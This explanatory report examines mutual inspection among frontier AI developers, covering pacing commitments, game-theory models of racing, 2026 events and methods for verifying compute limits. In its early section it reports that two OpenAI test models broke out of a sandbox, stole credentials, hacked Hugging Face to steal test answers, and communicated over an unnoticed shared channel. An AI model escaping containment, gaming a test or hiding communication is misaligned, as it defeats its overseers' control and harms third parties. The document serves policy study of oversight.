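# Mutual inspection among AI developers and the role of government sponsorship

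## What mutual inspection is and how it came to be proposed

Mutual inspection is a proposal that the companies building the most capable AI systems open their development work to examination, each on the condition that its rivals do the same. The idea arose because several of these companies say they would go more slowly, or keep to stricter safety rules, if the others did too, but none can check what the others are doing.

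Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026) that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other leading developers "also did so in a verifiable manner". The statement is weaker than a promise and depends on verification systems that nobody has built yet. Constellation Research reprinted the passage in *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts*, with the sarcastic reply that nobody could slow AI down now that the entire US economy depended on it. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told reporters in late July that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace development. Axios (2026), in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, in which two parties would both do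 better by cooperating but each has a reason not to.

### Terms

A *developer*, often called a lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the frontier, the highest capability of the time. *Pacing* means deliberately limiting the rate at which AI capabilities advance, without stopping all development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) distinguishes it from a pause, which halts progress and restarts it later. Pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as security and institutions catch up or fall behind. Leicht also complains that no one knows what this would mean in practice. That is a serious gap for inspection, because an inspector can check a cap on computing power or a ban on a certain kind of training run, but not a promise to go at a sensible speed.

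A *unilateral commitment* is a promise one developer makes about its own conduct, whatever others do. A *conditional commitment* takes effect, or stays in effect, only if named others do the same. (Anthropic's June passage comes close to one, though it names nobody.) If company A promises to slow down only after B does, and B promises to slow down only after A does, both can keep their promises without ever slowing down. A *mutual arrangement* is an agreement in which each party accepts the same duties and inspection in return for the others doing so. The parties can then start at the same time.

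*Verification* is any process that gives one party justified confidence that another is keeping the agreed rules. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that verification lets countries pursue shared commitments with more confidence that others are upholding theirs. *Site inspection* is the most thorough form of verification. Inspectors examine everything at a developer that bears on AI development, including computing clusters, training runs, research code, staff, and how the company uses its own models. *Government sponsorship* means state backing for an arrangement. It ranges from light support, such as convening a meeting or protecting participants from legal trouble, to powers of access, penalties and treaty guarantees.

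### How a developer makes a model

The case for inspecting more than the finished product rests on how developers build a frontier model. Staff first run research experiments, training many smaller models to find out which changes in design, data or training method are worth scaling up. Next comes pretraining, in which thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers (its weights) until it is good at predicting the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks such as fixing a faulty program, a grader scores each attempt, and the training process shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. After that, and often before anyone outside has heard of the model, the developer's own staff start using it, including to help run the experiments for its successor. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June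 that Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code. The developer releases the model to customers last, if at all.

A test of the finished model covers only one moment near the end of development. It can show that a model will help someone write a computer virus, but a pacing agreement would be about things the test can't show: how fast the developer is moving, how much of the research the models now do by themselves, and whether a stronger model is already running inside the company.

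An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 shows that AI models can cause harm before release. As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own testing. One of the two models was a research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release, so a scheme of pre-release tests would not have covered it.

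Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had for months been training models with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and that the company found this out only after the break-in. That is a good argument for inspecting training runs, but OpenAI's own staff had all the access an inspector could ask for and still took months to notice. An inspector with the same access and less knowledge of the systems might well have missed it too.

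### Testing, auditing and inspecting

Discussions of AI oversight tend to run together three different activities: testing a model, auditing a company's procedures and inspecting a site.

In testing before release, an examiner gives a finished or nearly finished model questions and tasks to see, for example, whether it can carry out a cyberattack. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry standards body for this purpose. The idea came from a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted a US-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself.

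An audit of procedures examines the company instead of the model. Developers publish safety frameworks, which state the dangers they look for and what they will do if they find them. An auditor checks whether the framework is good enough and whether the company follows it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US Congress, would license outside organizations to judge whether these frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) defends the bill by comparing it to financial auditing, where public companies do not decide whether their own books pass.

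Site inspection goes further than either. The most explicit proposal so far is *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an August 2026 guest commentary in AI Frontiers that credits its premise to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Under its "Whole-Lab Inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would get broad physical access to AI developers in each other's countries and could read, but not change, the developers' internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. Rival companies within one country could in principle grant each other the same access.

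Suppose a developer quietly trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own researchers. Testers never see the model because it isn't put forward for release. An auditor of procedures learns of it only if the framework covers internal models and the company mentions this one. A site inspector has a decent chance of finding it, because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time and the developer has to explain what they are being used for.

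### The events of 2026

Most of the proposals and commitments date from a period of about six months.

- 4 June: Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself*. Axios calls it the first explicit call by a frontier developer for a globally coordinated way to pause.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in. Altman says that it forced the company to pause its own model training.
- 28 July: Employees of several rival developers publish a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*.
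- 12 September: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, describes the response as a rare moment of agreement among competitors.
- 29 September: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX) sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sums it up as a four-point plan built on internal controls and independent audits.
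- 15 October: Anthropic announces its first embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.
- 30 November: Amodei publishes a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports two unilateral steps that came with it: a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, and a 14-day wait before the company uses a new frontier model to improve the next one.
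- 3 December: The White House publishes the first deadlines for the companies that signed the Accord, at the end of December and the end of January.

### The employee statement

The website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) listed 1,171 signatories shortly after publication. Nolan counted more than 1,200 on 29 July, and the think tank IFP later put the number above 1,300. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment.

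The text is only a few sentences long. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict well how much this would speed up progress, they say, but they see a real risk that capabilities will advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Industry, government and society may therefore need the option of slowing down to gain time. But each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and the world lacks the means to slow everyone at once. So the signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

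The signatories ask for tools for slowing down to be built, but they do not ask anyone to use them yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. The statement does not mention inspection. It also leaves open what the tools would be and who would operate them, which probably helped so many employees of competing firms agree on it.

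Some signatories added personal comments. The most relevant to mutual inspection is by John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines. He signed partly because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might become necessary. He also hoped the labs would begin work on coordination mechanisms "voluntarily, even before the USG [US government] gets involved." On that view, the companies could draft the rules of an inspection scheme among themselves and bring in the government afterwards.

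### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay turned the general request into a plan. He gives two reasons for coming to support pacing. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face incident. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar group of AI agents, equally misaligned but more capable, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making models reliably do what their makers intend.

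The plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess training processes as well as finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of the other companies.
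2. *Democratic coordination.* Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some useful forms of this are legally difficult, Amodei writes, and will need government support.
3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports his ranking of the possibilities. A ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible, shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

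Mutual inspection would combine the access in the plan's first step with the reciprocity in its second, though the plan does not use the term. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. That seems right but incomplete. An evaluator at Anthropic reassures OpenAI only if OpenAI can learn and trust what the evaluator finds, and Anthropic gets no reassurance in return until OpenAI admits evaluators on the same terms. Altman called the first step a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. He also said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

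Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that the company proposing to slow the race was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a strong objection to companies checking themselves, but a weaker one to competitors checking each other, since competitors have good reason to find fault. Competitors could, however, also agree to be lenient with one another.

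As of 6 December 2026, there is no arrangement in which AI developers inspect one another. The latest commitments under the Accord do not create one. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each of the six companies will hire its own external auditor, that the pledges remain voluntary, and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

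## Why one company's promise is weaker than a mutual one

A developer that promises on its own to slow down can change the promise later. Meanwhile, outsiders have little way to tell whether it is keeping its word, and if it is, its rivals gain ground. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. A company could bind itself by contract never to loosen its safety policy and still lose to a competitor with no policy at all. If it let outsiders in to verify that it had slowed down, the competitor would gain just as much.

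### How companies have rewritten their promises

The best-documented example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks first issued in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organization GovAI, explains that the original version set out capability levels and the safety and security measures each would require. According to Semafor, the policy also committed Anthropic to pause training a model that reached a certain threshold unless the company could be certain the model would be safe.

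On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead provides for a safety roadmap, published risk reports and outside review, with an appendix of commitments related to competitors. A board member defended the change as more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses asked to be tied to the mast because he knew he would want to change course later, and people make commitments for the same reason.

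Anthropic's explanation, in a passage quoted by PC Gamer, was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". So a company can decide to rewrite a promise because keeping it means falling behind rivals.

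Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of them now thought no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. That goes a little far, because Anthropic made the change in public, gave its reasons and keeps a changelog of every version. But the promise lasted only two years and five months, and a promise to stop at some future point of danger has to last until the danger arrives.

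In April 2025, OpenAI added an exception to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, saying that if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". The company set four conditions. It would first confirm rigorously that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. More recently, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

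One advantage of the clause over Anthropic's old pledge is that readers knew from the start what might loosen it. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the four conditions. One company's use of such a clause could also trigger another's. Suppose companies A and B both have one, and a careless newcomer releases a dangerous model. If A loosens its safeguards a little, B can then cite both A and the newcomer as reasons to loosen its own. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far safeguards can fall, but that limit depends on the least careful company in the market.

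A company that makes a promise alone can loosen it by editing a document on its own website, but a company in a mutual arrangement has to either persuade the others to accept looser rules or leave the arrangement.

### Why outsiders can't tell

In *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, Olson (2026) identified distrust as the critical barrier to overseeing the industry. Few people trust the companies or the safety advocates from inside them.

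Distrust hurts honest companies too. Outsiders can't tell a cancelled training run from a hidden one, because no new model appears in either case. A rival that would willingly slow down in return therefore doesn't know that the honest company has held back, and that company bears all the disadvantages of its restraint without changing anyone else's behavior.

Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks outside monitors would not solve this problem. Amodei had compared the monitoring of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to the work of banking regulators. Karpf replies that banking regulators only have an effect because serious government penalties back them up. He is right about banks, but competitors have a sanction that needs no government, because a company that learns in time that its rival is cheating can stop holding back. How much cheating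 that threat prevents depends on how likely the company is to find out, and a simple model from game theory can quantify the effect.

### A two-company game

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows their payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. The same payoffs apply to B, so each does better to race whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed. A promise by A to slow down doesn't help, because if B believes it, B's best reply is to race and get 4.

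Now let inspectors into both companies. Suppose they catch a secret racer with probability *p* before the cheating has paid off, and that both companies then race openly, for 1 each. A cheat gets 4 if the inspectors miss it and 1 if they catch it, so on average it gets

4(1 − *p*) + 1*p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Slowing gives 3, so it is the better choice when 3 > 4 − 3*p*. This holds when *p* > 1/3, so inspectors who missed six cheats in ten would still be good enough.

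That result depends heavily on the payoff of 4 for racing alone. If that payoff is *T* instead, the threshold becomes (*T* − 3)/(*T* − 1). If *T* is 10, inspectors have to catch 78% of cheats, and if it is 100, they have to catch 98%. Someone who believes that the first company to build a superintelligent system wins everything will want detection to be close to certain. Inspectors also have to catch the cheating before it has paid off, so in this game finding a hidden training run six months too late counts as missing it. The detection rate they can achieve depends on what they can examine.

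Inspection also doesn't get anyone started. If A expects B to cheat, slowing gives A an average of only *p* (1 if the inspectors catch B, 0 if they don't), while racing gives it 1. Both companies racing therefore remains a stable outcome even with good inspectors. Let *q* be the chance, in A's estimate, that B will slow down. With the original payoffs, slowing is the better choice for A when

*q* > (1 − *p*)/2*p*.

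Better inspection lets the companies begin with less trust. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, company A has to believe there is more than a 50% chance that company B will slow down. If they catch 80%, a 12.5% chance is enough.

Suppose that in the game without inspectors, racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the lone racer would suffer along with everyone else if its hurried model went wrong. If B slows, A now prefers to slow too, for 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still prefers to race. Each company's only reason to race is the risk that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. If *q* is the chance that B slows, slowing gives A an average of 3*q*, and racing gives it 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so slowing is better for A when *q* is greater than 1/2.

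Slowing is harder for A to justify when it has more rivals. Suppose it has five, each decides independently, and the payoffs depend on whether all of them slow. Each rival must then be about 87% likely to slow before A should, because the chance that all five slow is then 0.87^5, or about 0.5.

A developer that says it would slow down if its rivals did is describing the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would race even if every rival had stopped, but it would say the same thing, since it does best when the others slow down and it doesn't. Public statements therefore can't show which game the real companies are in, and this is a large part of the case for inspection, which helps in both games. The distinction also matters for what a single company can do, since in the assurance game one believable promise is enough. B's best reply to a partner that will certainly slow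 down is to slow down too.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

A well-known result from *Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, seems to point the other way. The paper models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and finds that danger can rise as teams learn more about their own capabilities and each other's. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, from none to full. Safety effort slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety effort wins. The more safety effort the winner has made, the less likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

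In one worked case, two teams each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and each team's capability is drawn at random from a range twice as wide as the range of safety effort. If neither team knows its own capability or the other's, both choose full safety in equilibrium, and there is no disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk of disaster is 1 in 3. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 5 in 12.

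Information can make the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is just behind can win by cutting safety slightly, whereas the same cut only slightly improves the chances of a team that doesn't know where it stands. The leader knows this, so when all capabilities are known, it can put only as much effort into safety as its lead allows, and none if the teams are level. However, the effect of learning the rival's capability is less robust than the paper's reputation suggests. If the range of capabilities in the worked case is halved, learning the rival's capability adds no danger once each team knows its own.

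The model sets no minimum level of safety, so a team that learns it is slightly behind can cut safety. A company under an agreed limit would have to break that limit to do the same, and inspectors could catch it. The model's result therefore doesn't apply to inspection tied to a limit, at least while the limit holds.

It would come back if the limit lapsed just after everyone had learned how close the others were, or if inspectors told rivals about research progress that the limit doesn't cover. Both risks are reasons for inspectors to tell rivals little more than whether a company is within the limit. If developers opened their sites before negotiating the limit, they would be close to the situation in the paper.

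### The November dispute over stopping alone

In the autumn of 2026, writers who mostly agreed about the dangers of AI argued over whether a company should stop without waiting for others. The blogger Scott Alexander began the dispute with a post called "Against SURA", short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to the definition quoted in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), companies worried about alignment must stop regardless of what they expect others to do, their worried employees should quit, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own. Alexander adds that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

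Alexander calls a global pause Plan A and considers it the best outcome, though an unlikely one. Plan C is everything else. He thinks a large share of the good outcomes lie there, in worlds where the race continues and the companies that take alignment seriously are in front. If those companies stop alone, they give up the lead. Decker (2026) argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* that because monitoring and delays are costly, a company can sustain them only if it has a lead over the trailing firms and some market power. If the leaders paused now, he argues, the trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks.

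The two sides can easily misunderstand each other, because people often hear "pause" as "pause alone". Alexander had made fun of this in a dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, in which one speaker proposes that America and China both pause and the other keeps replying that China would race ahead. The first speaker admits some real worries, for instance that China might refuse, or might agree and then secretly defect.

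Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts in practice to the same thing as open jingoism: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Any company in the race can use that argument. By his account, Plan C also requires the well-meaning companies to arrange a pause among themselves just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. The timing alone makes this look like a weak point, because companies that had never allowed each other to inspect their work would have to start in the few months when cheating would benefit them most.

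In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes at length in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander accepts that the companies might fail to arrange a pause. He repeats that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second a pause among the most alignment-minded companies. But he rejects pressing the better side to surrender if bargaining fails. He writes that he would like every country to disarm, but that no country should give up its nuclear weapons alone while its enemies keep theirs. Pace instead compares the situation to a safety company that starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of the competitor already building one. The two analogies have different payoffs. In Alexander's, it is good if the better side wins, but in Pace's the device may kill everyone no matter who builds it, so racing alone would be worth much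 less than 4.

Mowshowitz takes a position between them. He grants Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause probably won't happen and that many good outcomes depend on what companies do without one. But he expects reasonable forms of unilateral stopping to help on balance even then, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to keep building something that might kill everyone.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, made the most useful contribution to the design of an actual agreement. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) says that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's stronger version, a developer announces that it has stopped capability research, which could mean all its frontier training runs or those and its smaller capability experiments. The company defines the pause to suit its own teams, and moves its staff to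 alignment and product work instead of firing them. If other developers don't follow, it resumes training.

A limited pause of this kind gives up much less than surrender would. In the two-company game, suppose A stops for the first tenth of the period while B races. If B then joins, A gets 3 for the remaining nine-tenths, or 2.7. If B doesn't, A goes back to racing and ends up with 0.9, instead of the 1 it would have got by racing throughout. The pause is worth trying if A thinks there is more than a 1 in 18 chance that B will join. But this assumes that pausing for a tenth of the time loses only a tenth of the payoff. If AI is speeding up its own development, a short head start may grow into a long one, and then Alexander's worry is justified even for short pauses.

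Irving also questions the common assumption that a promise to pause if others do must be easier to obtain than a pause. A company that makes such a promise has to decide whether its condition has been met, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about what rivals intend. Irving says companies don't tend to act on evidence like that. This is a serious objection to conditional promises as they stand, including the one Anthropic came close to making in June, but it is also a good argument for inspection. An inspector's report that a rival kept its training runs under an agreed size would give a board a much better basis for a decision than a belief that the rival has probably slowed down. Irving's pause is harder to inspect because the company defines it for itself, so a second company that wanted to join would first need a definition that fits both.

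### Anthropic's delay and what it bought

Anthropic has since done something like a small version of Irving's plan. On 30 November it announced a delay of at least six weeks, which moved the start of pretraining from November to January. It also shifted more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

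The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how far the 42-day delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate was 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), though the group thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Even so, that is only about a twentieth of the original delay.

Amodei and the forecasters can both be right because they are measuring different things. Six weeks is a long time to delay a product, but Anthropic's research continues, so its staff can keep improving the methods they will use in January, and the delay does not slow other companies. The forecasters expect more from the company's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, although this looks like a much smaller sacrifice. They estimate that if Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the period in which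 AI rapidly accelerates AI research, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. This is probably because the wait recurs with each new model and interrupts the use of models to help build their successors. A mutual agreement that copied the six-week delay would therefore use the less effective measure.

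Anthropic now also has shareholders to consider. The share sale that Karpf had pointed to in September went ahead on 19 November and raised a record $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Such a company can explain a six-week delay to investors, but a year's delay while competitors carried on would be far harder to defend.

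### Whether a good example is enough

Amodei answers the charge that acting alone achieves little with what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure pushes the rest to adopt it. In his second essay on pacing, he describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect. He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, but that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

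Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the recruiting effect is real and usually good, though he suspects some candidates praise a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic. His larger complaint is that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices, and that even the best current practices are "woefully inadequate".

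OpenAI quickly promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators, which is some evidence for Amodei's view. But hosting a few evaluators is a small burden compared with falling months behind. In the two-company game, a good example works by penalizing a company that races alone, which loses recruits, customers and reputation. If that penalty is greater than 1, the lone racer's payoff falls below 3, the prisoner's dilemma turns into the assurance game, and one company's restraint can lead the other to hold back too. Amodei's account of recruiting makes it plausible that the penalty is above zero. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which suggests that the company did not then expect its example to be enough, at least for pausing.

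## What inspecting a whole development site involves

An inspection consists mostly of comparing records from different sources. The developer's list of chips should match what the chip makers sold it and what inspectors find in the racks. The jobs it reports should add up to roughly the amount of work those chips did, and its staff should describe the same projects. A developer that falsifies one record then has to falsify the others to match.

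The most detailed plans for such inspections come from research on agreements between governments, which assumes cheats with the resources of a state, so companies should if anything be easier to check. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task into four claims:

- The developer really ran the jobs it declared.
- Those jobs kept to the rule.
- Its known clusters (groups of chips wired together) did no other large jobs.
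- It has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

If all four are true, the developer can't have broken a rule about large-scale computing, by which Baker and colleagues mean thousands of high-end chips running for months. Smaller work can go undetected, which matters a great deal for some rules.

Suppose developers A and B have agreed that neither will train a model using more than 5 × 10^25 operations (the additions and multiplications that chips perform). Inspectors are now checking A.

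### Agreeing the rule and declaring the work

The negotiators have to turn an aim, such as slowing the growth of dangerous capabilities, into something an inspector can measure. A and B need to settle whether the total includes operations from reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and whether the total for a model built from an older one includes the older one's operations. If they leave such questions open, each can follow its own version of the rule and accuse the other of breaking it.

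Inspectors can establish that A kept to the rule, but not that the rule is effective. Baker and colleagues warn that a limit on operations may not prevent harmful capabilities. The limit also weakens over time, because better algorithms let a developer build a stronger model within it.

A then uses its own records to submit a *declaration*, an inventory of its sites, hardware and projects. Baker and colleagues propose that the declaration cover both the computing a developer owns and the computing it uses, including its training code, data and model weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a record of each training run, including the settings and copies of the model saved during training, that is complete enough for someone else to repeat the run.

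A writes the declaration itself, so it isn't proof on its own, but it commits A to one account. If inspectors later find a cluster that isn't on the list, they don't have to prove what A was doing with it, because leaving it out was already a breach. A should hand over the declaration before it learns which items the inspectors will check, so that it can't tailor its account to them.

### Counting the chips

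Inspectors take the inventory into the data centers and check it against the serial numbers on the chips. In the low-tech version that Scher and Thiergart describe, inspectors look for a random sample of the chips that should be there. They can then install cameras and monitor the exits so nobody can remove chips unnoticed between visits. Baker and colleagues add a practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors compare a building with its design to make sure it has no hidden rooms.

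This confirms the number of chips at those sites, which sets an upper limit on the computing A could have done there. A chip count can't show what the chips were doing or whether A has others elsewhere.

A may also rent chips from a cloud company, in a building that A doesn't control and shares with other customers. In that case A has the job records and the cloud company has the hardware records, so inspectors need both. The cloud company has less reason than A to hide a breach, although it may not want to lose a large customer.

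*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses two tools for rented computing. The first is a requirement that cloud companies check who their customers are. A US executive order, since revoked, set the precedent for foreign customers. The second is software that uses a customer's usage data to judge whether the customer is training an AI model. It works well when customers cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. It is also less accurate when a customer spreads its training over several providers, because each provider has only part of the usage data. This is a good reason to make developers declare every rental.

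### Reconciling computing use with reported jobs

The next step is *compute accounting*. Inspectors use the confirmed number of chips and the hours they ran to work out how many operations the chips performed. They then subtract the operations that the reported jobs needed, which leaves an unexplained remainder.

Suppose A has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that rate over 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The total is

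100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

That is enough for two training runs at the agreed limit. If A's reported jobs account for 95% of that total, the remaining 5% is about 5 × 10^24 operations, or what 5,000 of the chips could do in the month. This is a tenth of the limit, so a forbidden run couldn't fit in one month's gap but could be spread over ten. Inspectors should therefore keep a running total instead of starting from zero every month.

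The 40% figure is an unreliable estimate. Baker and colleagues report that a chip's utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the programming. If A's chips really ran at 45%, they did an extra 1.3 × 10^25 operations, two and a half times the gap the inspectors were worried about.

An honest developer may also report less computation than its chips performed. During training, chips often repeat calculations because this takes fewer resources than storing the results. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a company that reports a run of 10^25 operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25. An inspector who didn't know about the repetition would find a third of the chips' work unexplained.

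Baker and colleagues suggest three ways round these problems:

- Inspectors count the hours that chips were running, and assume that A ran its declared jobs efficiently.
- They estimate the operations from measurements such as power use, and limit how much repetition A may claim.
- They check whether each job's physical signature, such as its pattern of power use over time, is what a job of that kind should produce.

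The first is the simplest, but it depends on how efficient the inspectors expect a developer to be. A's 100,000 chips ran for 72 million chip-hours in the month. At 40% utilization, a permitted run of 5 × 10^25 operations takes 34.7 million chip-hours. If the inspectors assume that a competent developer would reach 50%, they allow only 27.8 million, and A has to explain nearly 7 million chip-hours although it did nothing wrong. If they assume 30%, they allow 46.3 million, and A could use more than 11 million chip-hours for something else without having to explain them. Baker and colleagues would assume high efficiency and help honest developers to reach it. That is sensible, but A would probably not want engineering advice from inspectors its competitor helped to choose.

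### Sampling the jobs

Inspectors can't study every job in a month's list, so they choose some at random. For each one, they read the code, look at the data and logs, and decide whether the job was what A said it was and whether it followed the rule. They can also repeat a short segment of a training run from a saved copy of the model to see whether they get A's next saved copy. Baker and colleagues point out that a developer may be able to fake results that pass, so a match isn't conclusive and further tests are needed.

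If a fraction *f* of the jobs breaks the rule and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With 300 checks, inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding a breach that affects 1% of jobs. If it affects 0.1% of jobs, the chance drops to 26%, and they would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. In the two-company game, a 95% detection rate deters cheating as long as the payoff from racing alone is less than 41, compared with 3 for mutual restraint.

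The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every breach they look at. If they recognize only half, their chance of finding the 1% breach falls from 95% to 78%.

It also matters whether inspectors sample jobs or chip-hours. Suppose one forbidden training run took up 5% of A's chip-hours but was only one of 100,000 jobs. Inspectors who pick 300 jobs at random have a 0.3% chance of picking it. If they instead pick 300 chip-hours at random and check which job each belonged to, they are almost certain to find it. They should therefore sample chip-hours to enforce a rule about large runs. This method is nearly useless for finding small experiments, since one that occupied eight of the 100,000 chips all month would turn up in such a sample only about 2% of the time.

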